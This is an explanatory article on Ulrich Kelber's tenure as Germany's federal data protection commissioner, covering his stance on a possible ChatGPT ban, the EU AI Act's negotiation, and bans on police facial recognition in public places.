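# Ulrich Kelber's positions on ChatGPT, facial recognition and AI supervision

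## Kelber's office and the laws he worked with

Ulrich Kelber (born 1968) is a German computer scientist and former Social Democratic politician who served as Federal Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information from January 2019 to July 2024. The German abbreviation BfDI refers to both the commissioner and the authority in Bonn that the commissioner leads. While he was in office, the EU drafted and adopted the AI Act, its law on artificial intelligence, and OpenAI released ChatGPT. Kelber said Germany could in principle block the chatbot. He also wanted the AI Act to ban automated recognition of people in public places, and he wanted data protection authorities, including his own, to supervise AI.

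Kelber could order very little of what he called for. The commissioner can issue binding orders to some bodies but not others, and can only advise on new laws.

The fullest record of his views is the BfDI's *32. Tätigkeitsbericht für den Datenschutz und die Informationsfreiheit*, the activity report for 2023 that he submitted to the president of the Bundestag, the federal parliament. Kelber wrote it in the first person and used it to press lawmakers on his requests, including a role for his own authority under the AI Act. The report is good evidence of what he wanted and why, but weaker evidence that he was right, because he was an interested party.

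### Career and term of office

Kelber studied computer science and biology at the University of Bonn. He entered the Bundestag in 2000 and worked in IT until 2002. According to *Ulrich Kelber*, a profile published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, he was deputy chairman of the Social Democratic (SPD) parliamentary group from 2005 to 2013, responsible for areas ranging from nuclear safety to consumer protection. He was then parliamentary state secretary, a kind of junior minister, in the Ministry of Justice and Consumer Protection until 2018. He gave up his seat to become commissioner on 7 January 2019. Both of his successors are law professors.

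Early July 2024 is a better date for the end of Kelber's time in office than 16 May, which some biographies give. The Bundestag elected his successor, Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, on 16 May, but Kelber kept working for several more weeks. His five-year term had expired in January 2024 with no successor in sight. In that case, section 12 of the Federal Data Protection Act, in the English version from activeMind.legal, obliges an outgoing commissioner to stay on for up to six months if the president of the Bundestag asks. heise online's *Data Protection*, a news story on the election, put the end of this transitional period at 7 July. On 25 June the authority was still sending parliament a formal opinion in the commissioner's name, BfDI's *Stellungnahme des Bundesbeauftragten für den Datenschutz und die Informationsfreiheit* (2024), and a farewell article, heise online's *BfDI Kelber*, described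 him as having a few days left.

Kelber would have liked a second term, but the Free Democrats and the Greens, two of the three governing parties, proposed the Bonn law professor Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider instead, according to *Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider soll neue Datenschutzbeauftragte werden* (2024). The third governing party, Kelber's own SPD, did not want to support him, according to heise online's *Federal Data Protection Commissioner announces resignation*, published two years later.

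Nobody held the post for most of that summer. The Gesellschaft für Datenschutz und Datensicherheit, in its *Stellungnahme zum Gesetzentwurf der Bundesregierung zur Änderung des Bundesdatenschutzgesetzes*, blamed the vacancy on civil service law, which it said makes it hard to recruit experts who are already civil servants of a German state. During such a vacancy, the authority's senior civil servant exercises the commissioner's rights. Specht-Riemenschneider took office on 3 September 2024, as BfDI (2024) announced the same day. She later stepped down for health reasons. The Bundestag elected Moritz Hennemann, a law professor in Freiburg, on 25 June 2026, according to MLex's *Hennemann elected as Germany's new data protection commissioner* (2026). He took office on 1 October, according to Stiftung Datenschutz's *DatenschutzWoche vom 05. Oktober 2026* (2026).

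### What the commissioner can order and what he can only recommend

The main law Kelber enforced was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018. It covers personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. Anyone who processes such data needs a legal basis, must keep to a stated purpose and may collect only what that purpose requires. The GDPR has no rules specific to AI, but a company that trains a model on text about real people is processing personal data and must follow the same rules as anyone else.

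Germany divides enforcement of this law between the federation and its 16 states. The BfDI supervises federal bodies, such as ministries, job centres, customs offices and the federal police, as well as companies that provide telecommunications or postal services. State data protection authorities supervise most other companies, along with clubs and freelancers, according to BfDI's *Competence of the Federal Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information*. A state authority would normally supervise a firm that sells a chatbot, which limits what a federal commissioner can do about ChatGPT.

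Kelber had enforcement powers within his own field. According to BfDI's *Tasks and powers*, the commissioner can enter premises at any time and without a specific reason, read files, order a body to delete data or handle it differently, and prohibit the processing altogether. The commissioner can fine companies but not ministries. Anyone who receives an order can challenge it in the administrative court. This happened after Kelber issued an order in February 2023 over the Facebook pages of federal bodies, which he considered unlawful. At the end of the year, the case was still in court and he was still recommending that the pages be switched off.

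The commissioner's powers had gaps even at the federal level. The commissioner cannot order the intelligence services to remedy violations, and Kelber asked the legislature to create that power. Kelber also had strong views on police use of AI, but Specht-Riemenschneider wrote in the BfDI report for 2024 that the authority lacked effective powers over the federal police.

The commissioner can only advise on legislation. The Bundestag, the government and the Bundesrat (the chamber of the state governments) can ignore the BfDI's opinions, and in Kelber's experience they often did. When parliament passed a law on the research use of health data in December 2023, he noted that it left out most of his recommendations. He had more success with a companion law on electronic patient records, where he won improvements for minors and for people without a smartphone. The BfDI report for 2023 also reviews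 ten recommendations from the year before, none of which Kelber could mark as completed. One was to set up an expert commission to review the use of AI in policing before lawmakers went any further, but the legislature had not taken it up.

Kelber did not accept that he was an opponent of technology. In his farewell, he called data protection officials fans of digitalisation who "hate fax machines", as quoted by heise online. He complained that ministries did not use the confidential advice on offer, which could have stopped bad ideas early and without embarrassment. According to the same article, he said much less about how slowly the supervisory authorities themselves can work.

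### How the authorities agree on a common position

Germany's federal and state data protection authorities meet in the Data Protection Conference (DSK) to agree on how to interpret the law they all apply. Specialist working groups prepare a subject, and the conference then adopts a resolution or a statement. The conference has no enforcement powers, so each authority still has to act within its own area. Specht-Riemenschneider argued at her first press conference that enforcement would improve if the law allowed the DSK to cooperate more closely, according to heise online's *Federal Data Protection Commissioner wants to focus on AI, security and health*.

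In 2019, Kelber's first year in office, the DSK issued the Hambach Declaration on Artificial Intelligence. By his account, his staff and the state authorities drafted it in a joint task force, which also wrote a paper recommending technical and organisational measures for people who build or run AI systems. In 2023 the task force was studying generative AI and working out which duties the data protection authorities might take on under the coming AI Act. It gave the DSK a progress report that November. Kelber's own list of principles for AI from that year contains little that is specific to AI. He asks for transparency, traceable results, sparing use of data, a fixed purpose, no discrimination and clear responsibility, several of which are already GDPR rules.

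At EU level, the counterpart is the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions. The board issues guidelines on applying the GDPR, for example on the size of fines, and can settle disputes between national authorities with a binding decision. It also comments on draft laws, and in 2021 it published a joint opinion with the EDPS on the AI Act. The BfDI represents all the German authorities on the board, with the head of a state authority, elected by the Bundesrat, as deputy. A contact point at the BfDI coordinates a common German position beforehand. Kelber therefore presented not only his own opinion on the board, though he did speak for himself elsewhere.

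His staff also worked with regulators internationally. In June 2023 the data protection authorities of the G7 countries declared that existing data protection law applies to the development, training and operation of generative AI. In October the Global Privacy Assembly, which has more than 130 member authorities, adopted a resolution on how to apply established data protection principles to such systems. Neither text binds companies, but they show that regulators well beyond Europe shared Kelber's starting point that AI has no exemption from data protection law and needs none.

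### The AI Act

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, works differently from the GDPR. Its rules depend on how dangerous a use of AI is, whether or not personal data are involved. Kelber's report describes four levels of risk:

| Risk level | What follows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | No new duties | A spam filter |
| Limited | Duties of transparency | A chatbot, whose users must learn that they are dealing with a machine |
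| High | Requirements for data quality, documentation, logging and human oversight | Software that ranks job applicants |
| Unacceptable | A ban | Scoring people by their social behaviour |

Most of the Act's text concerns high-risk systems, whose makers must meet its requirements throughout the product's life. The fiercest political arguments were about the top risk level, especially whether it should include live biometric identification in public places.

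Kelber wrote that the four levels correspond to a proposal made with his participation in 2019 by the Data Ethics Commission, an expert panel advising the German federal government. The match is looser than he suggests, because the panel proposed five levels, but both schemes range from no special rules at the bottom to a ban at the top.

The law took more than three years to pass. The European Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021. The Council, where the national governments sit, adopted its position on 6 December 2022, and the European Parliament adopted its own on 14 June 2023. Kelber welcomed the Parliament's version because it contained several bans that he and his European colleagues had called for in 2021. The three institutions then negotiated a common text and reached political agreement in December 2023.

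That last step is missing from the report for 2023, in which Kelber still describes the talks as under way and expects a decision early in 2024. He did not yet know, for instance, how far the Act would cover generative AI, so his comments on it in the report concern a draft. The Parliament had approved the final text by the time he presented his activity report in Berlin on 20 March 2024, a date taken from a press photograph (Photo12, 2024). The regulation entered into force on 1 August 2024, a few weeks after he had left office, while his post was vacant.

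Article 113 of the regulation staggers the dates by which companies must comply after its entry into force. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and the duties for providers of general-purpose models, the kind that underlie ChatGPT, since 2 August 2025. Most of the remaining rules, including the duties for high-risk systems in fields such as employment and policing, were to follow on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying those high-risk duties, which are now reportedly due in December 2027.

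The AI Act does not replace the GDPR. Kelber insisted in the BfDI report that he and the state authorities would remain responsible for data protection in AI systems, whoever ended up supervising the AI Act. His staff were helping to draft EDPB guidelines on how the two laws fit together. He had praised the AI Act's graded approach but was wary of extending it to the GDPR. In his farewell he wrote that "risk-based approaches" could at best supplement basic principles such as purpose limitation and data minimisation. Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis for using personal data even if the risk looks small, and that rule was already in force when ChatGPT appeared.

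## Whether Germany could ban ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023 OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy after an order from the Italian data protection authority. On 3 April the business newspaper Handelsblatt published a comment from Kelber's office about the chatbot. "In principle, such action is also possible in Germany," Kelber said, according to VOA. He added that this would fall under state jurisdiction. He outlined no plans for a ban but said Germany had asked Italy for more information about the Italian one.

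Most reports attribute the statement to Kelber himself, but a version on News Sniffer, a website that tracks changes to news articles, attributes it to his spokeswoman. She probably said it, since reporters often shorten "a spokeswoman for Kelber" to "Kelber" and seldom do the opposite. The difference matters little, because she would have been speaking for the authority.

iTnews Asia's headline, *Germany could block ChatGPT if needed, says data protection chief*, stayed fairly close to Kelber's remark, although he is not quoted as saying "if needed". PYMNTS's *Data Regulator Says Germany May Block ChatGPT* (2023) was looser. The Independent's *Germany considers ChatGPT ban* presented a legal possibility as an intention. Its article did not mention the state authorities or say that no ban was planned, so readers could not tell from it that Kelber had no power to block the service.

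### Italy's order

The Italian authority, the Garante, issued its decision on 30 March 2023. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) describes the order as a temporary limit on OpenAI's processing of personal data in connection with ChatGPT, so "blocking" is a loose word for it. The Garante told OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI withdrew the service because a chatbot cannot answer a question without processing what the user types.

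A data leak on 20 March had prompted the investigation. Some users had seen parts of other people's conversations, and for nine hours the exposed data also included names, billing addresses and the last four digits of credit cards, according to an OpenAI email to a customer, cited by VOA. The Garante also complained that OpenAI told users too little about what happened to their data and did not check their age, although they were supposed to be at least 13. The most serious complaint was that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting and storing personal data on a mass scale to train its models. This was harder to fix than a leak or a privacy notice, which a company can correct in days, because a company cannot easily remove people's data from a model it has already trained.

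The Garante offered to lift the ban if OpenAI met its conditions by 30 April. According to DW's *EU* (2023), OpenAI had to be more open about how it processed data, get users' permission before using their data to develop the software, and filter access by minors. Otherwise it risked a fine of up to €20 million or four per cent of its worldwide turnover. ChatGPT was back in Italy by the end of the month, after what Digital Watch (2023) called privacy improvements, but the Garante had not yet decided whether the training was lawful.

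### Who could have issued such an order in Germany

Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR allows a supervisory authority to impose "a temporary or definitive limitation including a ban on processing". The GDPR applies directly in every member state, so German authorities have the same power as the Garante. It also covers companies outside the EU that offer services to people inside it, including American companies such as OpenAI. *ChatGPT und Datenschutz* (2023), the federal government's answer to questions from the opposition party AfD, confirmed that OpenAI's processing of personal data had to comply with the GDPR. Kelber's office was therefore right that a ban was legally possible.

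Article 58 also provides for milder measures, such as a warning, a reprimand or an order to correct the processing by a set date, and an authority that skips them has to be able to defend its choice in court. Dieter Kugelmann, who led the German authorities' AI task force, told the newspaper Tagesspiegel that Italy's action was on legally "shaky ground", according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT*. (The same article is wrong that Italy had already fined OpenAI, which it had only threatened to do.) Yet Kugelmann also said that ChatGPT would face a ban if OpenAI could not show a legal basis for its training data. This threat was more pointed than Kelber's remark, and it came from the authorities that could carry it out.

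The state authorities, which supervise private companies, had power over OpenAI. Thuringia's commissioner stated this in a press release, TLfDI's *ChatGPT* (2023), eleven days after the Handelsblatt article. Each state authority acts only within its own state, so no single order could have banned ChatGPT throughout Germany. That would have required parallel orders, or a decision by OpenAI to withdraw from the whole country in response to one of them. The federal government could not impose a ban either. The AfD asked whether it could block ChatGPT "like the Italian government", but the Italian block came from the Garante, which is independent of the government. The federal government replied that the decision lay with the independent data protection authorities.

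German authorities could act against ChatGPT only because OpenAI had no office in the EU. Normally the GDPR's one-stop shop gives a company one lead authority for its cross-border cases, in the country of its main EU establishment. For many large technology companies that is the Irish Data Protection Commission, and a German authority that wants action against them has to work through it. A company without an EU establishment has no lead authority. Kelber explained in the BfDI report for 2023 that every European data protection authority was therefore responsible for ChatGPT in its own area. Italy could therefore act alone and within days.

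Kelber's own powers extended to federal ministries, several of which were testing language models in 2023. The development ministry ran a pilot called GPT4U in ten of its units, with the model behind ChatGPT hosted in Microsoft's cloud, according to an internal government paper published by FragDenStaat (2023). Suppose an official there pasted in a letter from a member of the public, including details of an illness, and asked for a summary. Kelber could have demanded to know which data the ministry was entering, on what legal basis, and where they ended up. If the ministry had no good answer, he could have ordered it to delete the data it held or banned it from processing any personal data with the tool.

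His order would have applied only to the ministry. It would not have affected an insurance company using the same model, because a state authority supervises that company. Kelber could not have told OpenAI to remove the letter writer's data from its training data, disclose where the training data came from or switch off ChatGPT in Germany. He could only have passed his findings to the state authorities and argued for a common position in the EDPB.

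### The case against a ban, and Kelber's own view

The digital ministry objected at once. "We don't need a ban on AI applications," a spokesperson said, according to Yeni Şafak's *Germany may consider blocking ChatGPT over privacy concerns* (2023). Two weeks later the minister, Volker Wissing of the Free Democrats, called a ban "completely the wrong way" in an interview that his party republished, FDP's *WISSING-Interview* (2023). He argued that if every European country copied Italy, nobody would develop AI applications in Europe, and Europeans would be left with American and Chinese systems. He wanted a quick EU law instead. He also complained that the states' data protection authorities reached different decisions, and wanted a stronger role for a body above them.

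Wissing argued from the economic cost of bans and did not address whether OpenAI was complying with the law. Italy's ban also weakens his argument a little, since it lasted only about a month and OpenAI made changes to get back in. But one short ban in one country is weak evidence of what would have happened if all 27 member states had imposed one. Axel Voss, a conservative member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, shared the economic worry. He told DW that developers would go elsewhere if Europe made things too complicated, and would return only to sell their products.

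Voss also signed an open letter to OpenAI that contains a better legal objection. Brink, Schwartmann and Voss (2023), in *Offener Brief an das US-Unternehmen Open AI als Entwickler des Textroboters ChatGPT*, called Italy's step disproportionate because it was premature. They wrote that the authorities did not yet have a clear picture of how the product worked, and that the state should not act on a hunch. Stefan Brink was himself a former data protection commissioner of Baden-Württemberg. The three thought questions should come before a ban, so they demanded to know what data OpenAI had trained on, what it did with users' input and how it planned to make money. They asked for a prompt reply so that nobody would have to prohibit the service.

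Kelber seems to have thought much the same. In May 2023 the Bundestag's digital committee held a hearing on generative AI, and the BfDI opinion for it, written in the first person, does not call for a ban on ChatGPT. The committee asked him about an open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, had called for a six-month pause in AI development. Kelber doubted that a pause would achieve much without coordinated work on its goals. He also rejected the letter's claim that AI systems cannot be reliably controlled, writing that they can be with suitable regulation and supervision.

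Kelber wanted rules to apply earlier in the process, to the developers of foundation models, the large models on which products like ChatGPT run. Developers should have to disclose the sources of their training data and how they had selected them, he argued, and enable people to exercise their data protection rights against the model itself. Otherwise, he warned, someone who wanted an error corrected might have to contact every company that used the model, now or in the future.

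Kelber thought minors' data should in principle stay out of training altogether, a stricter position than many developers took. He was more liberal than some regulators about age checks, and opposed making users identify themselves to prove their age because that would end anonymous use. The Garante had made access by minors one of its main complaints, so even if Kelber had been able to issue an order against OpenAI, he would probably not have copied the Italian one in full.

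### Questions to OpenAI and the move to Ireland

The state authorities chose to question OpenAI. They drafted a joint letter, coordinated through the DSK, and most of them sent it in April 2023, with a deadline of 11 June. Marit Hansen, the commissioner for Schleswig-Holstein, told AFP that they wanted to know whether OpenAI had assessed the risks of its data processing and had them under control. According to AFP's *Germany launches data protection inquiry over ChatGPT* (2023), they also asked how people could have their data corrected or deleted, and they were particularly concerned about minors' data. A second round of questions followed in the autumn.

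At EU level, the EDPB set up a ChatGPT task force in response to the Italian order so that the national authorities could share findings and avoid contradicting each other. Kelber's staff helped write its report, which he expected in the first quarter of 2024. It appeared in May as the EDPB's *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024). The Decoder's *EU data watchdogs tell OpenAI there's more work to do on ChatGPT* described it as preliminary.

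The task force's best-known finding concerns accuracy. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, but a language model produces likely text and can invent things about real people. OpenAI warned its users about this. According to Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024), the task force considered such warnings helpful but "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle". ChatGPT stayed online, even though this criticism concerned the basic way it works.

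Meanwhile the authorities sought agreement beyond Europe. The G7 statement of June 2023, issued jointly with an authority from the United States, where OpenAI is based, stressed transparency, people's rights over their data and the sparing use of data. The Global Privacy Assembly's resolution in October was more detailed and called for a suitable legal basis at every stage from a system's development to its use. Kelber considered it a particular success that 20 authorities had sponsored or co-sponsored the resolution. Neither document settles whether OpenAI was breaking the law or whether a ban would be proportionate.

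On 15 February 2024, OpenAI established OpenAI Ireland Limited, which made the Irish authority its lead supervisor for cross-border cases, according to the law firm William Fry. Kelber's statement in the 2023 report that OpenAI had no EU establishment was therefore out of date when he presented the report in March, and the Handelsblatt remark was largely out of date too. A German state authority that now wants to stop ChatGPT's data processing normally has to persuade the Irish authority. It can act alone in an emergency under Article 66 of the GDPR, but only for up to three months.

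Investigations that had begun before the move could continue. The law firm Loschelder had noted in its *Newsletter Datenschutzrecht* (2023) that the German review would continue after a move to Ireland because it also covered OpenAI's past conduct. The Garante also kept its older case, and in December 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a public information campaign. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal.

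### DeepSeek and ChatGPT's advertising

A German authority came closer to banning a chatbot in 2025, when Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, acted against the Chinese service DeepSeek. DeepSeek had no establishment in the EU, so the one-stop shop did not apply, just as it had not applied to OpenAI in 2023. Kamp concluded that DeepSeek was unlawfully transferring users' data to China, and in May she asked it to stop or to withdraw its apps from the German app stores. When DeepSeek did not comply, she reported the apps to Apple and Google in June as illegal content under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The two companies then had to decide whether to remove them.

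She took this route although Article 58 would have allowed her to ban the processing. A ban works well when the company obeys it, as OpenAI did in Italy almost immediately, but it may have little effect on a company in China with no office in Europe. European law can be enforced against the app stores, where most people get their apps. The Handelsblatt remark concerned only what the law permits, and the DeepSeek case suggests that enforcement can be the harder part.

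The German authorities have focused much of their attention on the people and organisations that use ChatGPT. In May 2024 the DSK adopted guidance on choosing and using AI applications. According to the version on the website of LfD Niedersachsen, the authority in Lower Saxony, organisations must define an application's purpose before using it. Public bodies must also check that this purpose falls within their legal tasks. A ministry with a pilot like GPT4U would have to begin with these two steps.

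In October 2026, the authorities in Lower Saxony and Hamburg each published advice about OpenAI's plan to show personalised advertisements to EU users of the free version of ChatGPT and the ChatGPT Go subscription, according to Stiftung Datenschutz. OpenAI will choose the advertisements using personality profiles built from past and current chats, device information and usage data, but only for users who consent. Those who refuse can choose advertising without a profile, which still uses the current conversation and basic details such as the user's general location.

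## The call to ban facial recognition in public places

For ChatGPT, Kelber could point to a law already in force, but he wanted a new ban on facial recognition and could only advise the people writing it. In the BfDI report for 2023, he recalled calling for this ban in 2021 through the joint opinion of the EDPB and the EDPS on the draft AI Act. The ban would have covered AI that automatically recognises personal features in publicly accessible places. He also pressed for a ban on predictive policing, the use of AI to forecast crimes.

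The AI Act calls most of what Kelber wanted to ban "remote biometric identification". Software measures a person's face, or another feature such as their gait, and looks for a match in a database, usually without the person taking part. An ordinary security camera does not do this. The police can run the software on live or recorded footage.

### The trial at Berlin Südkreuz

Germany was arguing about facial recognition well before the AI Act. In August 2017 the interior ministry, the Federal Police, the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) and the railway company Deutsche Bahn began a trial at Berlin's Südkreuz station. Systems from three manufacturers compared the faces of people in marked test areas with photos of 275 volunteers, according to the Bundestag's *Einsatz und Rechtsgrundlage von intelligenter Videoüberwachung* (2018). The photos were high-quality for the first six months. The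 testers then used poorer images from the station's cameras, which are closer to what the police often have of a suspect, according to the Bundestag's *Ergebnisse des Pilotprojekts zur biometrischen Gesichtserkennung am Bahnhof Berlin Südkreuz*.

The interior ministry declared the trial a success in October 2018, reporting a hit rate of over 80 per cent and a false alarm rate below 0.1 per cent. Even at these rates, most alarms can be false because wanted people are rare. Suppose 100,000 people pass the cameras in a day and ten of them are wanted. With a hit rate of 80 per cent and a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, the system finds eight of the ten but also raises false alarms for about 100 other people. An officer has to check all of these roughly 108 alarms, of which only about 7 per cent are correct.

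The number of false alarms also depends on how many photos the system searches. If false alarms rise roughly in proportion to the size of the database, a list of 2,750 people would produce about 1,000 a day in this example, and a search for one missing child would produce fewer than one. False alarms are therefore a much stronger objection to general manhunts than to a search for a single person. Facial recognition has also become more accurate since 2018.

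According to Proto Thema, the magazine Der Spiegel reported in January 2020 that the interior minister, Horst Seehofer, planned to use facial recognition at 134 railway stations and 14 airports. A paper before the Bundestag called the ministry's plans an existential danger to people's control over their own data. Seehofer dropped facial recognition from his police bill later that month. But *German authorities improve face recognition* (2020) reported that his ministry believed the existing Federal Police Act already allowed automatic analysis of camera images, so he had not necessarily given up on the technology.

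*Facial Recognition Technologies in the Public Sector* cites a 2019 press release in which Kelber's office urged restraint on facial recognition. He later held a public consultation on AI in policing. According to the BfDI's *Tätigkeitsbericht 2022*, it showed that the police were already using AI and would use more of it as the amount of data grew. Most participants wanted a public debate and a differentiated approach. At Kelber's suggestion, the DSK asked its working group on security to find out how German police were using AI in practice. He was therefore calling for bans before the authorities had a full picture of what the police were doing. That matters less for live facial recognition, because his main objection did not depend on how well any particular system worked.

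### What the joint opinion would have banned

The EDPB and EDPS's *Joint Opinion 5/2021* (2021) proposed a ban that covered not only faces but also gait, fingerprints, DNA, voice, keystrokes and other biometric or behavioural signals, "in any context". The two bodies reasoned that a system looking for a few people at a station or airport has to process the data of everyone there. People can walk past the system without noticing it, so it is hard to inform them, and they can hardly exercise their rights over data they do not know about. Computer Weekly quoted the heads of the two bodies as saying that such identification "means the end of anonymity in those places". They feared that people who expect the state to recognise them will be less willing to join a protest.

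More accurate software would not resolve this objection and might strengthen it, since even a system that never made a mistake would record who had attended a demonstration.

The Commission's draft banned only live identification by the police and allowed exceptions. The EDPB and EDPS objected to each of these limits. They argued that identifying people afterwards can be just as intrusive, for instance when the police go through footage of a political protest, and that a private security firm can threaten people's privacy in the same way as the police. They also expected the exceptions to undo the ban, because there would almost always be enough suspects at large to justify running the cameras all the time.

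The opinion proposed several further bans:

- sorting people by biometric data into groups such as ethnicity, gender, or political or sexual orientation
- inferring people's emotions, except for certain uses such as health or research
- social scoring of any kind, by companies as well as the state
- assessing how likely a person is to commit a crime
- large-scale remote identification of people online.

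The two bodies saw crime prediction as an attack on human dignity, because a computer would classify people's future behaviour regardless of their free will. They also expected police and courts to come to depend on the results.

Kelber repeated the call for a ban in 2022, when he helped lead the drafting of the EDPB's guidelines on police facial recognition. He warned of errors, discrimination and what he called an enormous potential for abuse. In the BfDI report for 2023, he wrote about digital identity schemes and argued that people can change a password but keep the same fingerprint for life. That argument applies equally to police databases.

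He sounded milder in June 2024, shortly before he left office. After a working group he chaired adopted a paper on facial recognition, he said that public use posed high risks and that society needed to set limits in order to benefit from the technology. In his statement in the BfDI's *Berlin Group adopts working paper on facial recognition technology* (2024), he rejected software said to recognise emotions or character, but did not mention a general ban. He was speaking for a group with members from all over the world, so this is weak evidence that he had changed his mind.

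### From the Commission's draft to the final Act

The Parliament came closest to what Kelber wanted, while the Council stayed near the Commission's draft.

| | Commission, 2021 | Council, 2022 | Parliament, 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live identification in public | Banned for police, with exceptions | Banned for police, with wider exceptions | Banned for everyone | Banned for police, with exceptions |
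| Later identification | High-risk | High-risk | Banned, except for serious crimes with a court's approval | High-risk, usually with approval |
| Biometric sorting by sensitive traits | Duty to inform people | Duty to inform people | Banned, except for therapy | Banned for certain traits |
| Emotion recognition | High-risk for police and border authorities | High-risk for police and border authorities | Banned in policing, border control, workplaces and education | Banned in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons |
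| Predicting a person's crimes | High-risk | High-risk | Banned | Banned if based only on profiling or personality |
| Social scoring | Banned for public authorities | Banned for public and private bodies | Banned for public and private bodies | Banned for public and private bodies |

Kelber had welcomed the Parliament's version, although it fell slightly short of his demands because it would have let the police search recordings for people connected with serious crimes.

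The German government did not fully support Kelber's call for a ban. Its 2021 coalition agreement had promised to rule out biometric recognition in public places through European law. But by early 2023 the government wanted to ban only live identification and allow later searches, according to documents described in Biometric Update's *Germany positioned to dig heels in over EU’s AI Act, biometrics use*.

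Article 5 of the final Act allows the police to identify people in real time to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may also do so to act against an imminent threat to life or a threat of terrorism, or to look for suspects in listed crimes, such as murder, if the maximum sentence is at least four years. Each use must target a particular person and stay within limits on time and place. A court or an independent authority must approve it beforehand, but in an emergency the police can start without approval and apply for it within 24 hours.

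Article 26 covers later identification. When the police search recordings for a suspect or a convicted offender, they must get approval beforehand or within 48 hours, but they do not need it to identify a potential suspect for the first time. They may not search footage unless the search is linked to a crime, the threat of one, or a missing person. They also may not make a decision that has adverse legal effects based on a match alone. These rules are among the duties for high-risk systems that have reportedly been delayed, whereas the Article 5 bans already apply.

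Lawmakers adopted none of the opinion's demands in full. They rejected the general ban on recognising people in public and left live identification by private companies out of Article 5. A supermarket that wants to identify its customers still has to comply with the GDPR, which allows this use of biometric data only in narrow cases, such as with explicit consent.

Kelber's side partly succeeded with the other bans. The lawmakers extended the ban on social scoring to companies, but it applies only if the score leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to disadvantages in an unrelated area of life. The ban on biometric sorting covers race, political opinions and sexual orientation but omits gender. Emotion recognition remains legal in policing. The Act does not ban all large-scale identification online, but it forbids building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting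 pictures from the internet or security cameras.

The ban on predictive policing prohibits police from rating someone as a likely offender based solely on a profile, but they may use software to support a human assessment based on verifiable facts linked to a crime. The ban generally does not cover forecasts of where burglaries will happen. Kelber did not oppose all automated analysis by security authorities. When the federal unit that examines reports of suspected money laundering received the power to analyse data automatically in 2023, he asked for strict limits on its use. According to the BfDI report, lawmakers met his request for an exhaustive list of the data the unit could analyse.

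### The case for police use

Live recognition is most useful when time is short. If someone has abducted a child, the police may have an hour before the next train leaves, and no officer can check every face in a busy station. Searching recordings can help after an attack, when investigators have a picture of the attacker but no name.

Supporters of internet face searches can point to Daniela Klette, a suspected member of the left-wing terrorist group Red Army Faction who had been in hiding for about three decades. In 2023 a journalist using a commercial face search engine found recent photos of her online, and the police arrested her in Berlin in February 2024. Dirk Peglow, chairman of the Association of German Criminal Investigators, argued that the police depended on modern technology and quickly needed any legal powers they lacked to use it. He said data protection "must not become the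 protection of perpetrators", as quoted in heise online's *Real-time facial recognition*.

Kelber's side argued well against general surveillance, but less convincingly against using facial recognition to find a missing child. A time-limited search for one child, approved by a judge, would cause few false alarms. It would still scan thousands of uninvolved people, but many of them would probably accept that. The Act's requirement to name a target also partly addresses the fear that cameras would run continuously. The remaining worry is that police will extend a system once it is in place, and the German record gives critics some support.

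Police in Saxony and Berlin were using a camera system that recorded number plates and drivers' faces and compared the faces with photos of wanted people. They disclosed little about it. According to Saleh Ihwas of the German Bar Association, the Saxon police did not even keep statistics on how often it worked, so nobody could tell whether it justified the intrusion. The BKA had also taken millions of facial images from the central police database for a test by a research institute. Heise online reported that the BKA considered the GDPR a sufficient legal basis for this, but that Kelber disagreed.

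### A ban in German law

The AI Act sets a minimum level of protection here. Police can use its exceptions for live identification only if their member state has passed a law allowing it. A state can allow fewer uses than the Act permits, or none, and it can also adopt stricter rules for later identification. Germany could therefore still adopt the ban that Kelber's side failed to get into the Act.

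On 24 June 2024, two weeks before Kelber left office, the Bundestag held a hearing on amending the Federal Data Protection Act. The government's bill contained no ban on biometric surveillance, but several experts wanted to add one. Matthias Marx of the Chaos Computer Club, a hackers' association, argued that people who feel watched may stay away from demonstrations. Simone Ruf of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil rights organisation, said the technology often misidentifies people who are not white. She thought the Act was the right place for a ban because it also applies to companies.

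Eike Richter, a constitutional lawyer at the Hamburg Police Academy, supported them. He explained that, in principle, German police may not use such identification until a law permits it, but that this safeguard was apparently not working. He saw no constitutional obstacle to an explicit ban and thought the constitution might even require one. According to heise online's *Data protection amendment*, the governing parties agreed that they did not want to use the loopholes in the AI Act.

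The agreement broke down that summer. In August 2024, a man killed three people with a knife at a festival in Solingen, and the coalition responded with a security package that would have let federal police compare faces with pictures on the internet. Schindler (2024), a legal scholar at the University of Kassel, told the Bundestag that this was a considerable interference with fundamental rights. The Bundestag passed the package in October, but the Bundesrat blocked the new police powers. The coalition collapsed in November, and the data protection bill lapsed without a ban.

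In September 2024 the DSK, the conference of German data protection authorities, stated that existing law was not a sufficient basis for police facial recognition. If lawmakers considered the technology essential, they had to write specific and proportionate rules for it, according to heise online's *Automated facial recognition*. The DSK was still asking for restraint, but it accepted that some uses might be lawful, which the 2021 opinion had ruled out for public places.

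### Frankfurt and the federal bills of 2026

Hesse took the opposite position to the experts at the hearing. Its parliament amended the state police law in December 2024, and since summer 2025 the police in Frankfurt have used live facial recognition in the district around the main station. With a judge's approval, they may search for missing people, victims of crimes such as trafficking, and people who pose a terrorist threat. The Frankfurt system has a clearer legal basis than the camera system in Saxony had. But the software still has to measure the faces of commuters and residents to find one person, which is what Kelber wanted to prevent.

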